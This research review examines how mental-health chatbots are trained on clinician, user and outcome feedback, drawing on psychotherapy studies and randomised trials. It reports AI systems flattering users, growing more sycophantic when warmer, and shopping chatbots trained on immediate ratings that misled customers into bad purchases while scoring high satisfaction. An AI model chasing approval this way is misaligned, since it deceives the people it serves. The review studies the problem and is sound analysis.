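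A developer can also drop whatever raters can't agree on. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues left the two skills that raters agreed on least out of their training reward. One was guided discovery, or using questions to help clients reach their own conclusions. Reply B's question to the woman about her sister is a small example.

In clinicians' ratings, the policy they trained improved from 0.15 to 0.57 out of 1 on the remaining skills, and the rate of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. But the reward added nine skill scores, each between 0 and 1, and subtracted only 0.1 for each kind of violation. Failing to respond to a crisis therefore lowered the reward by less than a one-point gain on a single skill's 0-to-6 scale would raise it.

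### Model judges against clinicians

Model judges do well on narrow questions. In *Please Reach Out* (2026), a judge that identified referrals to professional support agreed closely with a psychology-trained annotator (kappa 0.83 to 0.90).

GPT-4o also agreed well with the majority view of Bentley and colleagues' clinicians, with an alpha of 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 among the clinicians themselves. A majority view has less noise than any one person's, so the higher figure doesn't mean GPT-4o is better than a clinician. Chi and colleagues warn of the same effect in their data, where the two experts had a kappa of only 0.40 on endorsement. When Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as one more rater, overall agreement barely changed, at 0.76. The four models they tried as judges caught only 77 to 85% of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

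Broader judgements are harder for LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median agreement with experts of 83% across 13 studies, but 73% for a counselling rubric. In *TherapyGym*, the judge's skill scores correlated with the practitioners' at 0.56 on average.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four model judges with three experts on replies to 1,000 people seeking support. The judges ranked models much as the experts did for guidance and information (consistency ICCs of 0.85 to 0.95), but less reliably for relevance (0.31 to 0.73) and safety (as low as 0.26). They also gave empathy scores 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the experts did.

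We can learn little from these figures about using a judge as a reward. Badawi and colleagues first averaged each model's scores over all the conversations, which removes most of the noise. Training needs a score for each reply, and a judge that ranks nine models correctly may still be poor at choosing between two replies to the same person.

### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers train models on the spread of raters' opinions instead of a single verdict. If two of three clinicians approve a reply, *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) would train the model to predict a two-thirds chance of approval, whereas a majority vote would record a yes.

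In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of handling disagreement. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to messages about gender, then trained seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings.

| How ratings became training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
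| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority view | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, but hardly more than averaging, even though it gave the models about three times as many training examples as averaging did. The experiment is therefore good evidence against discarding disagreement, but weak evidence against averaging. It measured only toxicity, which everyone involved wanted to reduce, so it cannot show whether the trained models reflected a minority's idea of a good reply.

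Even if the reward model learns how much clinicians disagree, optimisation can remove that disagreement from the policy's replies. Suppose two clinicians prefer one reply and the third prefers another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in reward between the replies is log(2), or 0.69. If β, the optimisation pressure, is 10, training multiplies the odds of the majority's choice by e^(10 × 0.69), or about 1,000. A policy that originally wrote both replies equally often will then write the majority's choice 99.9% of the time.

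*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) addresses this by comparing each reward with the usual rewards from people with similar preferences. A 3 from a group as strict as rater C would then count as a good score. The researchers tested this on recommendations and text generation, where the group being served is known.

Developers of a support chatbot would first have to decide how to handle clinicians' differing standards. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three aims. A model can present the range of views, follow a specified view, or give each answer as often as people do. Presenting three clinical philosophies to someone in crisis would be unhelpful, and choosing between them at random would leave the person's care to chance. Following one view seems the most practical, but it requires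 someone to decide which view the model should follow.

Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they rate anything, so that a crisis line, for example, could give more weight to the outlook that suits its work. A general chatbot would have to change outlook as the conversation changed, which they call an open problem. They also propose more cautious behaviour or human review where experts disagree most. That is sensible for suicide risk, but defaulting to caution implicitly favours A's outlook over B's.

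Work on support dialogue has come close to this. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) describes a reward whose criteria change with the user's needs and preferences. Huang, Han and colleagues' CARE changes its priorities from turn to turn, but it learned them from majority votes. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) builds its method around different roles in healthcare. None of these trains a support model to preserve the differences between clinicians such as A, B and C.

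Jafari and colleagues have released their ratings, so a researcher could train one policy on each psychiatrist's scores and a fourth on the average. All three psychiatrists could then compare new replies without knowing which policy wrote them. If each psychiatrist liked the fourth policy nearly as much as the one trained on their own scores, averaging would look much less harmful than Jafari and colleagues fear.

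## Client, therapist and observer ratings in human psychotherapy

Jafari and colleagues could not find out which of their three psychiatrists was right, because no patient received the replies. Psychotherapy researchers, however, have tested since the 1970s whether ratings from clients, therapists or outside observers best predict which clients get better. Clients' ratings predict improvement slightly better than the others, but no group's ratings explain most of the variation in outcomes.

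### Whose rating predicts improvement

Much of this research concerns the therapist's empathy or the *working alliance*. The alliance consists of the client and therapist's agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy, and the bond between them. On an alliance questionnaire, a client might rate statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other".

*Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) combines results from 59 samples of clients, 3,599 people in all. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combines results on the therapeutic alliance from 295 samples, with more than 30,000 people. The table shows how strongly each kind of rating correlates with therapy outcome, with the number of samples in brackets.

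| Who gave the rating | Empathy | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 0.32 (38) | 0.25 (223) |
| Observer | 0.25 (27) | 0.22 (66) |
| Therapist | 0.20 (11) | 0.22 (40) |

The clients' lead over observers and therapists was not statistically significant in either review. Alliance ratings from partners and relatives who took part in the therapy predicted outcomes as well as clients' ratings did (0.25). Elliott's team updated its review in 2018 with 82 studies and just over 6,000 clients. Clients' ratings again predicted outcomes best, according to the news site Mad in America, and empathy accounted for about 9% of the variation in outcomes.

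That percentage is the square of the correlation. For a client's rating of the alliance, the correlation is 0.25, so the rating accounts for about 6% (0.25 × 0.25) of the differences between clients' outcomes. The other 94% depends on other things, such as how ill people were, what happened in their lives, and errors in measuring the outcome. If you pick two clients at random, the one who rated the alliance higher will have the better outcome about 58% of the time, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed. With therapists' ratings, the figure is 57%.

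Clients' ratings in these studies correspond to first-person feedback, but observers' and therapists' ratings don't match the kinds of feedback a chatbot developer could collect. The observers were usually trained, so their ratings fall somewhere between third-party and clinician feedback. In many of the older empathy studies, they heard only two to five minutes of tape, so they had far less information than the client. The therapists were judging their own work, which is more like a chatbot grading its own replies than a psychiatrist reading a transcript. Their low score for empathy is therefore not an argument against clinician feedback.

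Some studies directly tested how well therapists understood their clients by having them guess how the clients would describe themselves. The accuracy of these guesses had almost no correlation with outcome (0.08), though this result comes from only five samples.

### Ratings that follow improvement

A client whose depression is already lifting may credit the therapist. The alliance rating would then predict the outcome without helping to cause it. If early improvement had a correlation of 0.5 with both the rating and the final outcome (invented figures), that alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between rating and outcome, as large as the one for clients in the table.

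Flückiger and colleagues found some signs of this. Ratings from the last few sessions correlated at 0.30 with outcome, compared with 0.22 for ratings from the first five. But measurements taken close together tend to correlate more anyway. A better test is in 66 studies that reported the correlation before and after adjusting for factors such as the client's condition at the start and early changes in symptoms. The correlation fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. Studies that followed clients from session to session also found that changes in the alliance came before changes in symptoms.

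Early improvement probably explains little of the link between alliance and outcome, although researchers can adjust only for what they measured. *Psychotherapy Relationships* (2025), a handbook chapter, calls the relationship a powerful contributor to outcome as well as a predictor. That is plausible, but researchers cannot ethically test it by assigning clients to a bad alliance.

Clients often rate both the alliance and the outcome, so someone who answers questionnaires generously will make the therapist and their own recovery look good. The correlation between alliance and outcome was about the same whether the outcome came from clients (0.25), observers (0.22) or records such as days of sobriety and readmission to hospital (0.23). This is reassuring but not conclusive, because each figure mixes alliance ratings from clients, therapists and observers. The correlation was lower for dropout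 (0.18) and risky behaviour (0.17) than for a depression questionnaire that clients fill in themselves (0.28). However, the data on dropout and risky behaviour came almost entirely from treatment for drug and alcohol problems, where the alliance predicts outcomes less well anyway.

The overlap is more obvious in the empathy research. Elliott and colleagues counted client satisfaction as an outcome, and a client who felt understood is almost bound to be satisfied. They also cite an early review in which empathy ratings correlated at 0.62 with ratings of the therapist's genuineness and 0.53 with those of their positive regard. Clients may partly be reporting how much they like the therapist, much as the *SENSE-7* participants gave similar scores for every aspect of a chatbot's empathy.

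Choosing between two versions of a model is somewhat like choosing one therapist for everybody, so the relevant evidence is whether therapists whose clients rate them highly also get better results. Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, analysed 827 results from 152 studies and concluded that therapists contribute to the link between alliance and outcome, even after accounting for who rated each. Their method was indirect because it compared studies with many clients per therapist to studies with few.

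*A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* (2025), a smaller study of young people in mental health and addiction treatment, measured this directly. It found that therapists whose clients generally reported strong alliances were no more likely to have clients who did well. Outcomes depended instead on how strong each client found the alliance. If that is typical, alliance ratings can show which clients are getting on well with their therapist, but not which therapists get better outcomes.

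### Feeling understood without agreement

The working alliance includes agreement, but a therapist can reach it without being sycophantic. In a session that Flückiger and colleagues reproduce, a man in treatment for anxiety calls his thought diary "damned silly stuff" and wants the therapist to tell him what to do. The therapist neither agrees that the diary is silly nor tells him what to do. He says that keeping it is hard work, asks more questions, and learns that the man is unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. The researchers point out that therapist and client often have to negotiate to reach a strong alliance.

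On an alliance questionnaire, the woman whose sister left her out would say whether she and the chatbot agree on what she is trying to sort out. Reply B could score well on that even if its question about other explanations annoyed her. But on the questions about the bond, she could still give higher scores to a chatbot that calls her sister cruel.

Therapists can't make clients feel understood just by using the right sentences. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (2023) combined 43 samples and found virtually no relation between effectiveness and the mere presence of reflections, in which the therapist restates what the client has said. Timing and delivery seem to matter more. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that most AI replies follow a template that includes restating, and the psychotherapy evidence gives little reason to think the template itself helps anyone.

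More empathy isn't always better either. In exposure therapy, clients face something they fear until they learn they can cope with it. Nook and Zaki (2026) argue in *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science* that a therapist who shares too much of the client's anxiety may offer reassurance, which confirms the client's belief that they can't manage alone. They cite studies in which therapists who described themselves as more empathic carried out exposure therapy less well. Clients who rated such a session while still frightened might well prefer the reassurance.

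### Therapists who miss deterioration

*A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* cites figures for more than 6,000 patients in routine services, of whom 56% showed no reliable change and another 8% reliably deteriorated. Therapists seem to be bad at spotting which clients will get worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which therapists had to say which of 550 clients were likely to deteriorate. They named three, but 40 deteriorated, so they missed at least 37.

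The test was a little unfair. A therapist who thinks every client has a 7% chance of getting worse would be right to name nobody, because no single client is likely to. A later trial avoided this problem by asking therapists at sessions one, five and ten to estimate each client's chance of reliable improvement. Therapists who received no feedback on symptoms were too optimistic every time. This is better evidence that therapists misjudge progress. Clinicians who rate a chatbot's conversations may misjudge it too, since they know even less about how the person is doing.

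Routine outcome monitoring tries to correct therapists' optimism with the client's own reports. In its more advanced form it works like this:

1. The client regularly fills in a standard questionnaire about symptoms and daily functioning, often before every session.
2. Software compares the scores with the course that earlier, similar patients followed.
3. If the client is doing much worse than expected, the therapist gets a warning that the client is "not on track".
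4. Some systems add support tools, such as extra questions about the alliance or the client's motivation, to help the therapist find out what is wrong.
5. The therapist decides whether to change the treatment.

Clients use these questionnaires to report on their own condition, not to rate the therapist, so their responses are closer to delayed-outcome feedback than to a thumbs-up. However, the therapist sees the answers while there is still time to act on them.

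Researchers have tested monitoring in randomised trials, so the evidence about its causal effect is better than the evidence about the alliance's. They disagree about the size of the benefit. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* describes an early review of nine trials, which concluded that monitoring could halve the number of clients who deteriorate. Later reviews found smaller effects. The table shows the difference in symptoms between clients with and without monitoring, in standard deviations, from five of the meta-analyses that de Jong and colleagues compare.

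| Studies combined | All clients | Clients not on track |
|---|---|---|
| 6, using the Outcome Questionnaire (OQ) | not reported | 0.53 |
| 12, using OQ or a rival system, PCOMS | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 18, using PCOMS | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 39 in primary care, using various systems | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 58 in many settings, using various systems | 0.15 | 0.17 |

With an effect size of 0.15, a random client whose therapist received feedback does better than a random client whose therapist did not about 54% of the time. That would rise to about 65% with an effect size of 0.53. The 0.53 estimate comes from an efficacy analysis, which typically counts only clients who received the intervention as planned. The largest review also found that monitoring reduced clients' odds of dropping out by roughly a sixth.

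The true effect could be smaller than 0.15, because most of the trials measured success mainly with the same questionnaire they used to give therapists feedback. Clients who know that their therapist is watching their scores may start to report better ones without feeling better. The effect could also be larger when therapists use the feedback, since many in the trials ignored it. In some trials, up to half of the therapists didn't use it in their decisions, and in one trial a third never opened a report.

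Support tools seem to help clients who are not on track, with effect sizes of 0.35 to 0.49. Warnings without advice may only demoralise people, and a few studies of patients with severe mood or personality disorders found no benefit or even possible harm. Clients' symptom reports therefore contain information that therapists miss, but are of limited use unless somebody knows how to respond. A developer who trained a model on the same questionnaires would have no therapist to work out why a client's score had dropped.

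### Why a good predictor may make a poor reward

All these correlations come from therapists who were not being trained to maximise the rating. Therapists face some pressure to please, since clients can leave and some therapists worry that managers will judge them by their feedback scores. But nobody adjusts a therapist's behaviour over thousands of rounds to raise a score, and professional training limits how far most therapists will go to be liked.

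As an invented example, suppose a client's rating is the sum of how well the therapist understands them and how much the therapist flatters them, and only understanding helps the client. Among therapists, understanding has a standard deviation of 1 and flattery 0.5. If the two are independent and there is no noise, the correlation between rating and understanding is 1/√(1 + 0.25), or 0.89. Now suppose a chatbot's replies vary just as much in understanding, but flattery has a standard deviation of 2. The correlation falls to 1/√(1 + 4), or 0.45, even though people answer the same question just as honestly. Training on the rating would then mostly increase flattery.

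Clients in these studies had also chosen treatment, usually with a professional. In Elliott's 2018 review they averaged 25 sessions, whereas a chatbot user may rate a single reply a few seconds after reading it. Many chatbot users only want to vent, and a question about shared goals may mean little to them. The medium seems to matter less. Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.275 between alliance and outcome for therapy by internet, email, video or phone, almost the same as in person. But these clients had also signed up for a course of treatment.

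This research nearly always measures outcomes only for the client. If a client stops speaking to her family and her mood lifts, her score on a symptom questionnaire will improve, even if the break hurts her sister.

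## Randomised trials that measure people weeks later

Since 2025, researchers have published several randomised trials that record people's reactions to a chatbot straight away and check their well-being weeks later. The researchers tested finished models and did not train any on the outcomes they measured, so the trials can show whether a better-liked chatbot leaves people better off, but not how a model rewarded for good outcomes would behave.

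### Advice from a single conversation

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups got advice about their health, career or relationships, and GPT-4o had different instructions for each group. A ninth group chatted about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

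By then, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who also received suggestions from GPT-4o. More than 60% followed advice even when it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, symptoms and well-being into a single score, on which one point is roughly one standard deviation. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. At follow-up they scored only 0.02 points lower (with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), and the advice and hobby groups were both roughly back where they had started. The woman whose sister left her out would probably have acted on GPT-4o's advice if she had taken part, but a few weeks later, people who had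 received advice felt no better on average than people who had talked about a hobby.

Compared with participants who ignored the advice, those who followed it rated it about a point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better, and their well-being improved more. People who followed suggestions about their hobbies showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at the advice groups would miss this and might conclude that the advice had worked. People who followed either kind of suggestion may have been more willing to make changes in their lives, or more eager to tell researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

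Giving GPT-4o access to participants' personal details did make a small difference. These participants followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and scored 0.05 points higher for well-being at follow-up, but they still did no better than the hobby group.

About 6 to 8% of participants got meaningfully worse on short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, whichever conversation they had. Without the hobby group, it would have been easy to blame the advice. But the hobby group had only about 250 people, so the trial could easily have missed a rise of three percentage points in the advice groups. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies and did not recruit people in crisis, so the trial provides little evidence about the users clinicians worry about most.

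### Liking, wanting and well-being

A single conversation may be too short to help or harm anyone. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had people talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or taking an interest in the user's life. To do this, they used a method called a steering vector:

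1. Language models wrote thousands of pairs of replies. One reply in each pair sought a relationship and the other kept its distance.
2. The researchers used these pairs to find a direction, v, in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Adding v made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made distant replies more likely.
3. During the trial, they added a multiple of v at one layer of the model:

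new activations = old activations + λ × v

The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and set λ to one of five values, from −1 (cold and formal) to 1 (very warm), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Written instructions could have produced similar differences, but users can override instructions in conversation. In tests, steered models kept their style even when a simulated user asked for a different one.

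Steering the model to be warmer also raised its score on a test of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. These settings are just outside the range used in the trial, but participants who got a warmer model probably got a more agreeable one too.

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, and about 90% completed it. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics. The table compares people who used relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with those who used relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0).

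| Measure | Difference for relationship-seeking versions | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| The model was engaging (0–100) | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| The model was helpful (0–100) | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 | Difference grew |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 | Measured at the end |
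| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | Measured at the end |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant | Measured at the end |

Kirk and colleagues distinguish *liking*, which is how pleasant people find the conversations, from *wanting*, which is the desire to continue them. Across the five versions, both peaked with λ at 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the model's warmth seems to have put people off. Over time, however, liking and wanting moved in opposite directions. People got used to the warm versions and found them less engaging, but their sadness at the end of each week increased. Well-being did not follow the pattern of either liking or wanting.

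The confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so even a benefit as small as the 0.15 that psychotherapy clients get from routine outcome monitoring is very unlikely. Participants did feel better immediately after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this difference shrank over the month.

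The evidence about wanting is less solid. The increase in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of them may have been reacting to the end of the study. The researchers also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to want the model more while liking it less, but about a quarter would have fit this pattern if liking and wanting had risen or fallen at random. The comparison between groups is more convincing. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern.

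Emotional conversations were also more appealing than political ones at first, but after a month, people who had them had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). The researchers suspect that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit more than they caused direct harm. In a separate study, they had 1,506 people hold one conversation and checked on them about a month later. The people who had discussed emotional topics all month were doing about as well as this group, and those who had discussed politics were doing better. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies.

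A developer who compared these five versions on first-day ratings would probably have chosen a fairly warm one. The developer would have overestimated how much people would enjoy it by the end of the month, and users' well-being would not have improved. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama with λ at 0.28, which is near the most engaging setting. That would be expected if developers train on early reactions, although they may have had other reasons to make their models friendly.

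Ratings may change with repeated use whatever the model does. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. Repeated use had a larger effect than personalisation on how useful and close the model seemed. The trial ended on the fifth day, so we don't know how participants fared afterwards.

### Agreement, voice and time spent

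Ibrahim and colleagues varied agreement more directly in their three-week trial. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Participants assigned a model discussed personal topics with it every other day. Users of the agreeable model felt more understood than users of the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them.

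These good feelings did not carry over into the rest of their lives. They felt no better understood by other people, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, by 0.2 standard deviations. Spending less time with others did not explain this gap, so the agreeable model seems to have changed how they judged that time. The researchers planned the satisfaction measure in advance but labelled it exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

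OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the effects of voice and topic in a 28-day trial, the same one in which Shi and colleagues found a shift towards choosing AI listeners. The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report how well-being changed among the 981 people who finished.

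People who used either voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely on a four-point scale than those who used text. They were also 0.07 to 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT on a five-point scale. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent. These effects are tiny. Loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77 points at the start, so a difference of 0.04 points is about 0.05 standard deviations.

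Fang and colleagues adjusted these comparisons for how long each person used ChatGPT, which partly undoes the randomisation. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If the voice did any harm by keeping people talking, the adjustment could hide it. Across the whole trial, people became slightly less lonely but socialised less. No group went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

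The trial's most worrying finding is only a correlation. People who spent the most time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for differences at the start. But nobody assigned them to heavy use, so something else might explain the link. For example, someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also ended the month lonelier.

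Data from ordinary use have the same problem. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, but the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or events in these users' lives caused this. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, to lower well-being about a year later. Only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and all of them had chosen to use the service.

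Developers should still take these correlations seriously, because some developers treat frequent use as a sign that users are satisfied. If heavy use does make people lonelier, rewarding a model for it would make the problem worse.

### Chatbots built for therapy

The most encouraging results come from chatbots designed to treat people. The best known is Dartmouth College's Therabot, which learned from examples of good therapy. Its developers needed three attempts to find suitable material, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). They first used conversations from peer-support websites, and the model replied to a depressed user that it wanted its own life to be over. They then tried transcripts of educational therapy videos. This version's replies included phrases like "Mm hmm, go on" and usually traced the user's problems to a parent.

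Finally, the team wrote its own hypothetical scenarios with evidence-based replies, which took three years and the work of more than 100 people. Psychologists and psychiatrists advised on Therabot throughout its development, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Therabot is therefore closer to a chatbot trained on clinicians' feedback, in the form of example replies, than to one trained on users' ratings.

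In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. For the first four weeks, Therabot prompted its users to talk, and for the next four they could start conversations themselves. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19% among users at risk of eating disorders. Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average, and rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

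Those percentages compare users with themselves eight weeks earlier. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved anyway. The waiting list helps correct for this, since the people on it joined under the same conditions and had the same eight weeks to recover. When Therabot users improve more than people on the waiting list, that is good evidence that getting Therabot helped more than waiting.

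Comparing Therabot with a waiting list cannot show why it helped. Its users also got regular prompts, knew a reason to expect improvement, and had researchers monitoring their conversations. People on the waiting list knew they were not getting the treatment, and some may have put off looking for help elsewhere. John Torous, a digital psychiatry expert who was not involved in the trial, told the New York Times (in an article reprinted by The Star) that the design could not rule out similar effects from ChatGPT or even a game of Tetris.

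*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a small later trial that assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. ChatMind is a therapy chatbot app that helps people set goals and find small steps towards them. The table compares the trial's results with those of two meta-analyses of earlier trials. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* covers ten trials for depression and eight for anxiety. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes the other meta-analysis, which covers 18 trials and 3,477 people. The figures are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean fewer symptoms.

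| Comparison | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind against no intervention | −0.47 | −0.37, not significant |
| ChatGPT against no intervention | −0.44 | −0.27, not significant |
| ChatMind against ChatGPT | About 0, not significant | −0.11, not significant |
| CBT chatbots against control groups | −0.40 | −0.03, not significant |
| 18 trials against waiting lists, books and other controls | −0.26 | −0.19 |

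ChatGPT did about as well as the therapy app ChatMind, which supports Torous's doubt. But with only 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT, the trial could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on scores on a second depression questionnaire. Some participants came from a well-being app with the same parent company as ChatMind, and none was in psychiatric treatment.

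Other results from 2026 are mixed. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) also reports no benefit. Offering people access is a harder test than asking them to complete sessions, because some will hardly use the chatbot.

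Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a study in which people treated for social anxiety received feedback from either a human therapist or an AI. They expected more from the human, but their anxiety fell almost as much with the AI. Expectations before treatment differ from ratings after a conversation, but here they too were a poor guide to how much each option would help.

### How often approval predicted benefit

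Only Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues compared versions of a chatbot on both immediate approval and later well-being. The better-liked version did not leave people better off in either trial. Kirk and colleagues also compared conversation topics, and the conversations that appealed more at first led to slightly worse emotional health. These are only three comparisons, two of them from the same trial, but they closely resemble the choice a developer makes between two versions of a model.

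The Therabot trial is not evidence for or against relying on users' approval. Its users liked Therabot and got better, but the people on the waiting list had no chatbot to rate. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app called Flourish, 58% of participants mentioned improvements in overall well-being when asked what the app was like. Enthusiastic comments like these also cannot show whether a less popular version of the app would have helped participants just as much.

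The answer may be different for people who are ill. Most participants in the trials by Kirk and Ibrahim were from the general public, and many had little distress to relieve. A person with depression has more room to improve, and has to keep using a treatment for it to work. Of the people assigned to ChatMind, 39% completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of those assigned to ChatGPT. If people like a therapy chatbot enough to finish the course, their approval could help them recover, even though approval did nothing for healthier people who were chatting because they were paid to.

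*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, considers the evidence of benefit stronger for structured therapy chatbots than for companion chatbots. But much of that difference could come from what researchers compared them with. Chatbots look most helpful when compared with nothing, and much less helpful when compared with another AI conversation. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* warns that control groups are often poorly matched, as when researchers compare an engaging chatbot with a little educational material.

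In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people with depression to one of two versions of the same therapy chatbot, one warmer than the other. They could collect ratings after every session and measure symptoms at eight weeks. They could use Kirk's steering method to produce the two versions, and include a waiting-list group to see whether either version helped at all.

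## Training a model on later outcomes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the most developed attempt to train a model on later outcomes. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), they trained shopping chatbots on judgements that simulated customers made after finding out what they had bought. A language model simulated the outcomes.

### Judging advice after its consequences

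Someone who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by promising too much. RLHS replaces the guess with an outcome from a *world model*, which predicts what will follow from the person's choice:

1. A simulated customer with one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see every feature, but the customer can't.
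2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves with nothing.
3. The world model reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer compares this experience with a conversation with another shop's chatbot and picks the better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these choices, using either DPO or a reward model.

Llama 3.1 70B simulated both the customer and the outcomes. It generated each outcome without seeing what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot gained nothing by exaggerating. The simulated outcomes can still be wrong, but the errors don't systematically favour chatbots that mislead people.

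Liang and colleagues also scored each customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when a suitable product was available for $1,438 scores 0.77. The table shows results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True benefit |
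|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate judgements | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reward model, immediate judgements | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Reward model, hindsight from a smaller world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers would have been better off leaving the shop than trusting a chatbot trained on immediate judgements. Training on judgements made in hindsight fixed this, though it lowered satisfaction somewhat. It worked almost as well when the model behind the small chatbot also simulated the outcomes. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and online course advice gave similar results.

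Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants had a requirement to meet, read the chatbot's answers, made a choice and rated the service. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
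| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

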